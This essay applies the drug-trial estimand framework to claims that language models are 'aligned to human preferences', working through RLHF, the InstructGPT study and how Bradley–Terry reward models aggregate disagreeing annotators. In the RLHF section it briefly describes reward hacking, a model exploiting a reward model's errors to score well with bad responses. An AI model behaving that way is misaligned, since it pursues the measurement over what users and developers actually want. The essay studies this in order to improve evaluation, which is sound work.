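# Stating the estimand before claiming that a language model is aligned to human preferences

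## What an estimand is and how preference training works

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The term comes from statistics and has had a formal place in drug testing since 2019, when regulators agreed on a guideline under which companies state which effect of a medicine a trial will measure before they decide how to measure it. Preference training adjusts a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, using people's judgments of its responses. Developers commonly describe the resulting model as "aligned to human preferences". As a statistical claim, this phrase is incomplete because it doesn't specify whose preferences are meant, which requests the model is given, or how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

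The answer can change with each of these. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models using 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain, who each talked to two anonymous models at once and then chose between them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Rankings also depended on which quality participants judged. xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work at Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that sampling matters. They have released their data.

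The mix of requests has a similar effect. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided votes from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, into four groups by the language of the request. They looked for a "lottery", a set of probabilities for picking each model, that no rival would beat on average. On the pooled votes, the lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they looked instead for the lottery with the best result in its worst language group, the probability was spread over four models from four companies.

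Even with the same people and requests, changing the averaging rule can reverse the verdict. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives an example where 70% of users slightly favour an option and 30% strongly oppose it. Suppose each member of the majority gains 1 from the option and each member of the minority loses 4. The option wins a vote 70 to 30, but its average utility, which is the mean over people of how much each values it, is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The claim "people prefer this" is therefore true only if it refers to the vote.

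### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Statisticians distinguish the estimand, which is the quantity of interest, from the estimator, which is the procedure applied to the data, and the estimate, which is the resulting number. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a primer for medical researchers, illustrates these terms with ASCOT, a trial of the drug triamcinolone in patients having surgery after a serious eye injury. The estimand was how much adding the drug to standard surgery changes the share of patients whose eyesight score improves by at least 10 points in six months, regardless of whether patients switched groups or took other treatments. The estimator compared the two groups using every patient with a recorded outcome, including those who had not kept to their assigned treatment. The estimate was 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from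 −8.6 to 15.6, so the drug appeared to have little effect on that measure.

A preference claim has the same three parts. A company might want to know how often British adults would prefer its new model's responses to the old one's, over the questions those adults actually ask. That share is the estimand. The company pays 1,000 online workers to judge responses to 200 questions written by its staff, then calculates the share of votes for the new model. That procedure is the estimator, and its result, say 58%, is the estimate. Hiring 10,000 more workers would shrink the margin of error around the 58%, but it wouldn't make the staff's questions any more like the ones British adults ask.

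### The regulators' guideline

In 1998 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical rules, issued a guideline on trial statistics called E9. It recognised one kind of effect, based on the "intention-to-treat" principle, which requires trials to follow and analyse all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they went on to take. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, known as E9(R1) and adopted on 20 November 2019, recognised other kinds as well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as guidance in 2021, under the title *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*. By early 2024, according to Kahan and colleagues, regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada, China and three other jurisdictions required estimands in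 applications.

Training slides from ICH (2021) illustrate the problem with a real regulatory application for dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug. Some patients in the trial took rescue medication, an additional drug that doctors give when blood sugar stays too high. The company replaced the readings taken after rescue with the patient's last reading before it, while the FDA's reviewer ran an analysis that kept all the readings. The company was estimating the effect the drug would have if no rescue medication were available, and the FDA was estimating its effect when patients could take rescue medication as needed. According to ICH, the two disagreed because nobody had settled beforehand which of these effects the trial would estimate.

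The older labels did not prevent such confusion. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) notes that in many analyses reported as intention-to-treat, investigators stopped following patients once they left their assigned treatment or took something else. Kahan and colleagues describe an asthma trial whose investigators called their analysis intention-to-treat, which a reader would take to mean that it included patients' data even after they took rescue treatment or stopped early. But the investigators had marked all readings after those events as missing, and their statistical model in effect filled in what the readings would have been without those events. The published number therefore described what would have happened if every patient had stayed on the drug and nobody had needed rescue treatment. A reader could find this out only by knowing how that class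 of model behaves.

The remedy in E9(R1) is for investigators to state the trial's objective, translate it into an estimand, and only then choose an estimator that suits the estimand. They then conduct a sensitivity analysis, varying the assumptions behind the estimator to see whether the result holds while keeping the estimand fixed. An analysis with a different estimand cannot serve as this check, since there is no reason to expect two different questions to have the same answer. If the estimand cannot be estimated reliably, investigators may return to the first step, but they should not let the available data or a favourite method determine the question.

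An estimand has five attributes. PIONEER 1, a 26-week trial of semaglutide tablets in 703 adults with type 2 diabetes, illustrates each. The *treatment condition* is what the trial compares, here semaglutide at one of three doses and placebo. The *population* is the patients whom the question concerns, here adults who had so far managed their diabetes by diet and exercise. The *variable* is what investigators record for each patient, here the change in HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent months. The *summary measure* turns the individual values into one figure for the population, such as the difference in mean change between semaglutide and placebo. The last attribute is the handling of *intercurrent events*, which are events after treatment begins that change what a measurement means, such as the use of rescue medication, or make it impossible, such as death.

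Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, find only four attributes in the guideline and doubt that its drafters meant intercurrent events to be a fifth. But the drafting group's slides list five, as do Kahan and colleagues. Five is more useful here because it lists intercurrent events separately.

ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. Stopping the drug is an intercurrent event, and the estimand must specify what it means for the question. When a patient leaves the study and can no longer be reached, the result is a gap in the data, which is handled by the estimator. The two often occur together, and whether an absent reading counts as missing depends on the estimand. A reading that nobody took after a patient received rescue medication is missing if the question is how patients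 fare whatever else they take, but it was never directly needed if the question is how they would have fared without rescue medication. A reading after death belongs in neither category, because no one could have taken it.

### Five ways to treat rescue medication

In the PIONEER 1 trial, patients on placebo took other glucose-lowering drugs much more often than patients on semaglutide. *Safety of Semaglutide* reports that 15% of the placebo group took rescue medication, compared with 7%, 2% and 1% of the groups on 3, 7 and 14 mg of semaglutide. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) counts all additional glucose-lowering drugs, including those patients started after stopping the trial tablets, and reports 19.7% on placebo and 4.0% on 14 mg. E9(R1) offers five strategies for handling an event such as taking another drug, and each produces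 a different estimand.

Under a *treatment policy* strategy, rescue medication counts as part of the treatment. Investigators use the reading at week 26 whether or not the patient took rescue medication. They compare starting on semaglutide with starting on placebo, with other drugs as needed in both groups. ICH notes in its slides that an effective drug can look weaker on this measure when the rescue medication also works and the placebo group takes more of it.

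A *hypothetical* strategy uses the reading a patient would have had in a specified situation that did not occur, such as one where rescue medication was unavailable. Nobody can observe that value for a patient who did take rescue medication, so investigators have to predict it. They also have to describe the situation precisely, because "if the patient does not take rescue" could mean that the pharmacy has none or that the patient is well enough to do without it, and the two would give different readings.

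A *composite variable* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. Investigators might define success as a worthwhile fall in HbA1c without rescue, so any patient who needs rescue counts as a failure regardless of later HbA1c readings.

The *while on treatment* strategy uses only what happened before the event, such as the last reading before rescue began. It suits questions about symptoms while a patient is taking a drug. The comparison becomes hard to interpret when one group reaches the event sooner than the other, because the two groups' readings then come from different stages of the disease.

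Finally, a *principal stratum* strategy narrows the population to patients who would not take rescue on either semaglutide or placebo. This group differs from the patients who took no rescue during the trial, because someone who managed without it on semaglutide might have needed it on placebo. Each patient receives only one of the two treatments, so investigators cannot tell from the trial who belongs to the stratum.

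Kahan and colleagues show how much one patient's value can vary between strategies. The patient scores 3 after one month, stops treatment, and scores 5 after two months. The two-month comparison uses 5 under a treatment policy strategy, 3 under a while-on-treatment strategy, and 0 under a composite strategy that gives everyone who stops a zero. A hypothetical strategy uses the score the patient would have had by continuing treatment. The example sets this score at 9, but it would not be observed in a real trial. A principal stratum strategy limited to people who would not stop treatment excludes the patient.

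*PIONEER 1* (Aroda, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2019), the main trial report, states a treatment policy estimand and a "trial product" estimand, which is the effect of semaglutide tablets without rescue medication. *Advances in GLP-1 treatment* reports that, under the trial product estimand, the 14 mg dose lowered HbA1c by 1.4 percentage points more than placebo did. Quoting that figure as "the effect of semaglutide" leaves out that it is the effect without rescue medication.

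Trial statisticians still disagree over which of these questions deserve an answer. Hernán and colleagues argue that what would have happened "had rescue been withheld" is irrelevant to decisions and nearly impossible to estimate validly, because that situation never arises in real care. They also object that "while on treatment" is not an estimand, because it specifies which data to use but not which quantity to estimate. They would start by describing the treatment strategy in full, including when a patient may stop or switch, so that it is clear which later events depart from it. Keene and colleagues, most of whom work for drug companies, including the maker of semaglutide, reply that prescribers do want to know what the drug itself achieves. They note that the European guideline on diabetes trials describes the no-rescue estimand, and that treatment policy estimates also rest on untestable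 assumptions whenever patients are lost to follow-up. Both groups expect investigators to state the question before the number, and researchers making claims about preferences can adopt that part of the framework without taking a side.

### How preference training works

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for statisticians. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, and train it further on examples of good responses written by people. People then compare responses, because most find it easier to pick the better of two than to write an ideal one. An annotator, a person who judges responses for a study or for training, sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. In an example that the paper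 takes from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second response.

To turn many such choices into something a computer can optimise, developers assume that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a score, or reward, *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

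P(A preferred to B, given x) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can be used to estimate the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

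The reward model is a second neural network that computes the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which would produce words, with one that produces a single number. They then train it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula, by maximising the average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the recorded comparisons. Once trained, it can score responses that no person has seen.

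The last stage adjusts the language model itself so that its responses score well. If developers pursued the score alone, the model could move into territory where the reward model is wrong and collect high scores for bad responses, a failure known as reward hacking. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model with which this stage began:

maximise, on average over prompts: expected reward − τ × (divergence of the new model from the starting model)

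The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the old model's, and τ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for this stage, also works in small steps to keep the model from moving too far at once.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the reward of a response equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best new model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can replace the reward with τ times the log ratio. DPO still assumes that each response has one score and that choices depend only on differences between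 scores.

The score *r(x, y)* in these formulas depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the annotator, as though everyone who judged them shared one scale and differed only by chance. Liu and colleagues call this an assumption of homogeneous feedback and say that real annotators violate it because they vary in expertise, attention and values. Richer models include a reliability parameter for each annotator or a personal reward function. But Liu and colleagues consider it harder to decide what to estimate: an average utility, the utility of one subgroup, a separate utility for each person, or a compromise acceptable to all. An ordinary reward model computes one particular average over the people who supplied its data, whether or not its developers chose that average.

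*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes reward models as still central to the later stages of training, but developers now often retrain them repeatedly instead of relying on a single round of human comparisons, and some use strong language models in place of people to make the judgments. In that case, "human preferences" describes the target indirectly at best. The same paper notes that a reward model can predict choices accurately on data like its training data and still be a poor guide once a language model is optimised against it.

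### From a drug trial to a preference claim

One common way to compare two finished models is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's response to the other's. Liu and colleagues give a general formula for it:

win rate of model 1 over model 2 = average, over prompts x and over responses y from model 1 and y′ from model 2, of P(y preferred to y′, given x)

The formula shows the models and the distribution of prompts explicitly, but not the people choosing. The last term depends on those people, so it has no value until someone specifies who they are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the target population of annotators its own symbol, alongside the one for the distribution of prompts.

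The population of a preference claim includes the people, the prompts they or others write, and the pairs of responses they compare. The pairs are the easiest to overlook. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, an algorithm kept choosing the match-ups with the most uncertain results to reduce the number of participants needed. The published score is the number of points a model would be expected to win if it met each of the 27 others once. The score therefore describes a different population of pairs from the one people judged, and the study uses a statistical model to estimate it from those judgments.

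In 2024, Binette and Reiter proposed an estimand framework for evaluating machine learning in general. Applying all five attributes to preference training, as the table does, is a proposal under examination and not established practice.

| Attribute | In a drug trial (PIONEER 1) | In a preference claim |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment condition | Semaglutide tablets at a stated dose, against placebo | The exact model versions under comparison, with their settings and standing instructions |
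| Population: people | Adults with type 2 diabetes managed by diet and exercise | The people whose preferences the claim is about, and the weight each group carries |
| Population: prompts | No counterpart | The requests over which the claim should hold, by topic, language and difficulty |
| Population: response pairs | No counterpart | Which responses meet which, and how often |
| Variable | Change in HbA1c from the start to week 26 | A choice between two responses, with or without ties, or a rating; overall or for one named quality |
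| Intercurrent events | Rescue medication or stopping the tablets, with a strategy for each | Events such as abandoning the conversation or turning to another tool midway, with a strategy for each |
| Summary measure | Difference in mean change between the groups | Win rate; Bradley–Terry score; Borda score (a response's average rate of being preferred to its alternatives); average utility; win rate in the worst-served group |

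The analogy to a clinical trial is weakest for training itself. Patients in a trial receive the treatment and their outcomes are the result, whereas annotators' choices are used to train the model, which may then go to entirely different people. A comparison of finished models, like the one Petrova and colleagues ran, is much closer to a trial. "Aligned to human preferences" can therefore refer either to the reward function that training tried to recover from the annotators or to the quantity that a later evaluation estimates. These two estimands may involve different people, prompts or averaging rules.

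The variable is also an imperfect fit. ICH defines an estimand by what the outcomes would be in the same patients under each treatment, but a trial observes each patient under only one. A participant who reads two responses side by side sees both, which removes that difficulty. But the choice gives no value for either response alone, and choices can form a cycle. Khalaf and colleagues construct a group in which 80% prefer model 1 to model 2, 80% prefer model 2 to model 3, and 80% prefer model 3 to model 1. Giving each model a single score cannot reproduce that pattern, whereas mean changes in HbA1c can always be ranked. What participants judge also matters. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, 65% of the judgments on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of those on the overall winner, so a claim about trust would rest on a minority of the answers unless its summary measure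 gave ties a value.

Intercurrent events are the least settled row of the table. Little can intervene when an annotator reads two short responses and clicks on one, and a model's refusal is better treated as part of the response than as an intercurrent event. More can happen during a longer conversation. Petrova and colleagues warned participants who typed one-word messages or stopped engaging, and removed those who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample. This is routine quality control if people disengaged at random. But if some disengaged because the models bored them, removing them is like excluding patients who stopped taking a drug, and the ranking then describes only people who stay interested. Removing so few people can hardly have changed the ranking much, but many more may leave in ordinary use, where nobody pays them to continue.

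## InstructGPT: about forty labelers judging one company's prompts

In 2020 OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 could continue almost any text but often failed to do what its users asked. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three ideas for other stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the requested story. The main result is that labelers, the paper's word for annotators, preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The paper gives enough detail about the labelers, the prompts and the instructions for a reader to work out what that 85% estimates.

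### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive its reply. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so the team first asked its labelers to write some. At the start of 2021, OpenAI released an early InstructGPT trained only on example answers. Customers could try it on a web page called the Playground, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Their prompts became the main source for the final model. Of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, 26,584 came from customers and 6,623 from labelers.

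The team removed near-duplicates and accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID to keep any one customer from dominating the data. It used prompts from the Playground, where consent was easier to obtain, and left out those from finished products built on InstructGPT. The prompts therefore show what people typed while trying out a model, which may differ from what the public types into a working application. More than 96% of the prompts were in English. Labelers classified 45.6% of the customers' prompts as requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% as open questions and 11.2% as requests for ideas.

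The team's final test used 3,196 prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Each customer contributed 1.81 prompts on average, so there were about 1,800 customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's networks.

Customers had written these prompts for an earlier InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. On public test sets, InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, and on French-to-English translation. A computer scores those tests against known answers, so they measure a different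 variable as well as using different prompts. Still, a customer who mainly needed translation would have had reason to prefer GPT-3, even though it lost 85% of the comparisons.

### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. It screened candidates for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked responses by quality, and the researchers measured how often these judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and an average grade of 6 out of 7.

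This is a reasonable way to hire careful raters, but it selects people whose judgments resemble those of OpenAI's researchers, and the study then measured those raters' judgments. Such a sample cannot represent the public, and Ouyang and colleagues do not suggest that it does.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of these respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The customers who wrote the prompts were not given a similar survey, so it is unknown how closely the labelers resembled them.

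### Judging someone else's request

In the InstructGPT study, labelers judged responses to prompts that customers had written, whereas investigators in a drug trial measure blood sugar in the same patients who took the tablets. Ouyang and colleagues asked the labelers to infer what each customer wanted, and they warn that a labeler could misread what the writer meant.

One of the paper's sample prompts asks for ten science fiction books to read next. Unlike the person asking, the labeler doesn't know which books that person has already read or liked, and can only judge whether the list looks sensible. Labelers also didn't know how someone would use the text. The team at first had them mark responses as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about that use.

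The instructions for the final evaluation combine two questions. Labelers are to judge whether a response follows the user's intention and helps with the user's task, which requires a prediction about another person. In borderline cases, they are to consider which response they would rather receive themselves from a customer assistant, which requires their own preference. The variable is a judgment made on a customer's behalf under OpenAI's written guidance, with the labeler's own taste deciding close cases.

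Paid labelers' judgments are not necessarily worse than those of the customers who wrote the prompts, since a labeler may check facts that a customer in a hurry would miss. But no customers judged the responses to their own prompts, so the data can't be used to estimate how often they would have disagreed with the labelers. LMArena avoids this problem by having its visitors judge the answers to their own requests.

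### What the labelers compared

The largest InstructGPT and the GPT-3 it was built from each have 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Labelers preferred the larger InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons (95% confidence interval). In most comparisons, they also preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

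The 85% figure depends on how the researchers prompted GPT-3. A common way to make such a model follow instructions is a "few-shot" prompt, which places several worked examples before the request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour writing such prompts, and the team kept the one the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT won 71 ± 4% of comparisons against GPT-3 with this prompt. GPT-3 itself hadn't changed, so the few-shot text accounts for the 14-point drop. A claim that people prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 therefore has to specify what text accompanied the request.

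The team also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. InstructGPT beat the FLAN version in 78 ± 4% of comparisons and the T0 version in 79 ± 4%. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of tasks. Public collections favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

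### The test with new labelers

A model trained on forty people's choices might have learned their quirks. To check, OpenAI hired a second set of labelers from the same vendors. These "held-out" labelers contributed no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. They agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% among the training labelers.

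The team ran a similar check on the reward model. It divided the training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and tested how well the model predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the choices made by labelers in the held-out groups, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the training groups.

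Both results are good evidence that the preference for InstructGPT did not come from a few individuals, and the first suggests that it did not come from the screening test either. Neither is much evidence about people outside this workforce. If contractors on these platforms liked long, tidy answers more than other people do, the held-out labelers would share that taste, and the model would pass the held-out test because of it. The five-group check draws on an even narrower set of people, since all of them had passed the same screening. Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need further study.

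The agreement rates also don't show whether labelers disagreed because their tastes differed or because they chose carelessly. If 84% of a large group always preferred one style of response and 16% always preferred another, two members picked at random would agree about 73% of the time. They would agree equally often if everyone had the same taste but made a careless choice 16% of the time. Only the first group has a lasting minority, which loses every vote. Telling the two cases apart requires several people to judge the same responses, but to save money OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

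How far the result extends probably depends on the type of prompt. GPT-3 often did not attempt the task, as with the frog story, and it is hard to imagine a population that would prefer three unrelated story ideas. The direction of the 85% result therefore probably holds well beyond the labelers, even if the exact figure does not. The result is weaker evidence about questions that divide people by their values, because only 0.8% of the test prompts asked for a moral judgment and 11.2% for an opinion. InstructGPT could have won by a similar margin while handling such questions in a way that many people dislike.

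### Two instructions that changed the target

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. A response could still win on helpfulness if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as therapy or loan applications. Ouyang and colleagues explain that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about", but that training a model to put them first would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work.

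The reward model and the 85% figure therefore have different estimands:

| Attribute | Training the reward model | The 85% result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment condition | No fixed comparison; most responses came from models trained on example answers | InstructGPT against GPT-3, both with 175 billion parameters |
| People | About 40 screened contractors | The same team, with a separate check on unscreened workers |
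| Prompts | Four fifths from Playground customers, one fifth from labelers | Playground prompts from customers absent from the training data |
| Response pairs | Every pair among four to nine responses to a prompt | One response from each model |
| Variable | Ranking, with helpfulness first | Preference, with truthfulness and harmlessness first |
| Intercurrent events | Labelers could skip a prompt | Labelers could skip a prompt |
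| Summary measure | One score per response, fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula after dropping ties | Win rate |

The order of priorities hardly matters for an ordinary request, such as a story about a frog, but it matters when a user asks for something harmful. A labeler following the training instructions would reward a response that complied, then mark it down in the final evaluation. As this training would lead one to expect, InstructGPT usually follows instructions even when the result could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

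Instructions can also give labelers a preference they might not otherwise have had. OpenAI told labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When researchers later asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible. Without it, many of the labelers might have preferred a response saying that the pumpkin would be destroyed.

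The other choice was to leave some prompts unjudged. OpenAI asked labelers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and generally to skip it if they lacked the expertise to judge the responses. Labelers marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear, which gives a rough idea of how many could have been skipped for that reason. Skipping removes short, cryptic requests that were perhaps clear to the person who typed them, and specialist questions where a wrong answer may be hardest to notice. The 85% therefore describes prompts that a contractor could understand and felt able to judge.

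If labelers decided to skip after reading only the prompt, skipping narrows the population of prompts but keeps the comparison between models fair. But the labeling screen showed a response beside the prompt, with the skip button above them. A labeler could have skipped a difficult prompt because the response was confusing, yet kept the same prompt if a good response had made its meaning clear. The models' responses would then have influenced which comparisons counted, much as a drug's side effects influence which patients stay in a trial. A study can guard against this by having labelers decide whether a prompt is clear before they see any response.

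### Whom the model is aligned to

In a section on this question, Ouyang and colleagues say that the model is aligned to the preferences of the labelers, who were paid to follow instructions, and of the researchers, who wrote those instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also had an influence because they chose what to ask for, and their interests could conflict with those of the people using their products. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps users on its site as long as possible, which the users may not want.

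The InstructGPT paper presents the study as showing that the method can align a model to one specific group for one specific application, and does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. It says that aligning a system to everyone's preferences at once is impossible, and suggests models that different groups could adapt to their own values. It also says that the average labeler's preference may not always be the right target, and that when a text particularly affects a minority, it may be better to give more weight to labelers from that minority.

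The broad claim that readers might take from the paper is:

*InstructGPT is aligned to human preferences.*

The data support this one:

*Contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, and instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's response to that of GPT-3 without example prompts in about 85% of comparisons. The prompts were ones that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground for earlier InstructGPT models, almost all of them in English, and that the contractors felt able to judge.*

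The narrow claim is still a substantial finding: a modest amount of human feedback made a model far more useful for the tasks that OpenAI's customers brought to it. Extending the claim to other people requires either data from them or an argument that they would judge these responses the same way. That argument is easy to make for the frog story, but the study provides little support for it on a moral question.

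### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose now

Recent documents on much more capable models give far less detail about the people who shaped them. OpenAI describes the training data for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as including information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Those are roughly the three groups that shaped InstructGPT, but the description doesn't give the size of each group or how much each contributed.

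OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, states that the company trained the model partly on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. OpenAI and its vendors also created data, in some cases with experienced professionals who produced examples of real office work. Earlier OpenAI models generated further material. The summary does not give the number or countries of the people who judged responses, how OpenAI chose them or what instructions they followed. System cards, the reports on testing and safety that companies publish with new models, concentrate on other subjects. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section on page 7, while the section on how well people can monitor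 the model takes up more than 25 pages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a short passage on crowd workers. According to the card, Anthropic finds these workers through data platforms, and they help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. The passage covers fair pay and safe working conditions, but not how many workers there are, their backgrounds, the prompts they see or the instructions they follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version's card, found no meaningful differences in the part about training.

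These gaps matter less if human comparisons now play a smaller part in training, but a reader cannot tell without knowing how large that part is. The stated target has also changed. Anthropic says the later stages of training aim for behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution, which is public, so anyone can compare the model's behaviour with it. A win rate among crowd workers would be weak evidence that the model follows the constitution, because workers may prefer a response that departs from it.

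## One reward model fitted to people who disagree

A reward model gives each response a single score, so if annotators disagree because they want different things, that score has to combine their preferences. The rule for combining them is the summary measure in any claim that training aligned the language model to those people. Developers don't have to choose this rule, because it follows from the formula they fit and the pairs of responses they show annotators.

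Suppose annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. The annotators fall into three groups with the utilities below, and each annotator always picks the response they value more.

| Response | Utility to 51% of people | Utility to 29% | Utility to 20% | Borda score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.182 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.645 | 0.209 |
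| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.345 | 0.309 |

A wins a majority vote against either rival, by 51% to 49%. B has the highest Borda score, because 49% of people prefer it to A and 80% prefer it to C, for an average of 64.5%. C has the highest average utility, because a fifth of the people value it far more than anyone values A or B. A developer could use one of these calculations to support the claim that "people prefer this response" for any of the three.

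### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda score

Standard training ranks B first. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when annotators compare all pairs equally often and the data are unlimited, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the central equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

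The proof is short. Write p(a, b) for the share of people who prefer response a to response b. Training looks for the scores r that minimise this loss:

L = −(sum over pairs a, b) [p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + p(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))]

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so for each response a the condition simplifies to:

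(sum over the other responses c) [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

The win rates that the model predicts for a response a must therefore add up to the same total as the win rates people actually gave it. Adding ½ to both totals, as though each response had also tied with itself, makes the predicted total f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c. Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, a response with a higher actual total must have a higher reward score. The Borda score is the sum of the win rates people gave a response, divided by its number of opponents, so reward scores and Borda scores rank the responses in the same order.

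In the example, the fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.38 for B and −0.46 for C. They reproduce each response's total exactly but give the wrong percentage for every pair. The model predicts that 41% of people prefer A to B, 61% prefer A to C and 70% prefer B to C, when the true figures are 51%, 51% and 80%. Three scores have only two independent differences, which is too few to fit three unrelated percentages, and the best compromise ranks B above A even though a narrow majority prefers A to B.

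An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that for an isolated pair of responses, the best score difference is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the first response, so the response that most people prefer always scores higher. The scores can go against the majority only when a third response links the comparisons.

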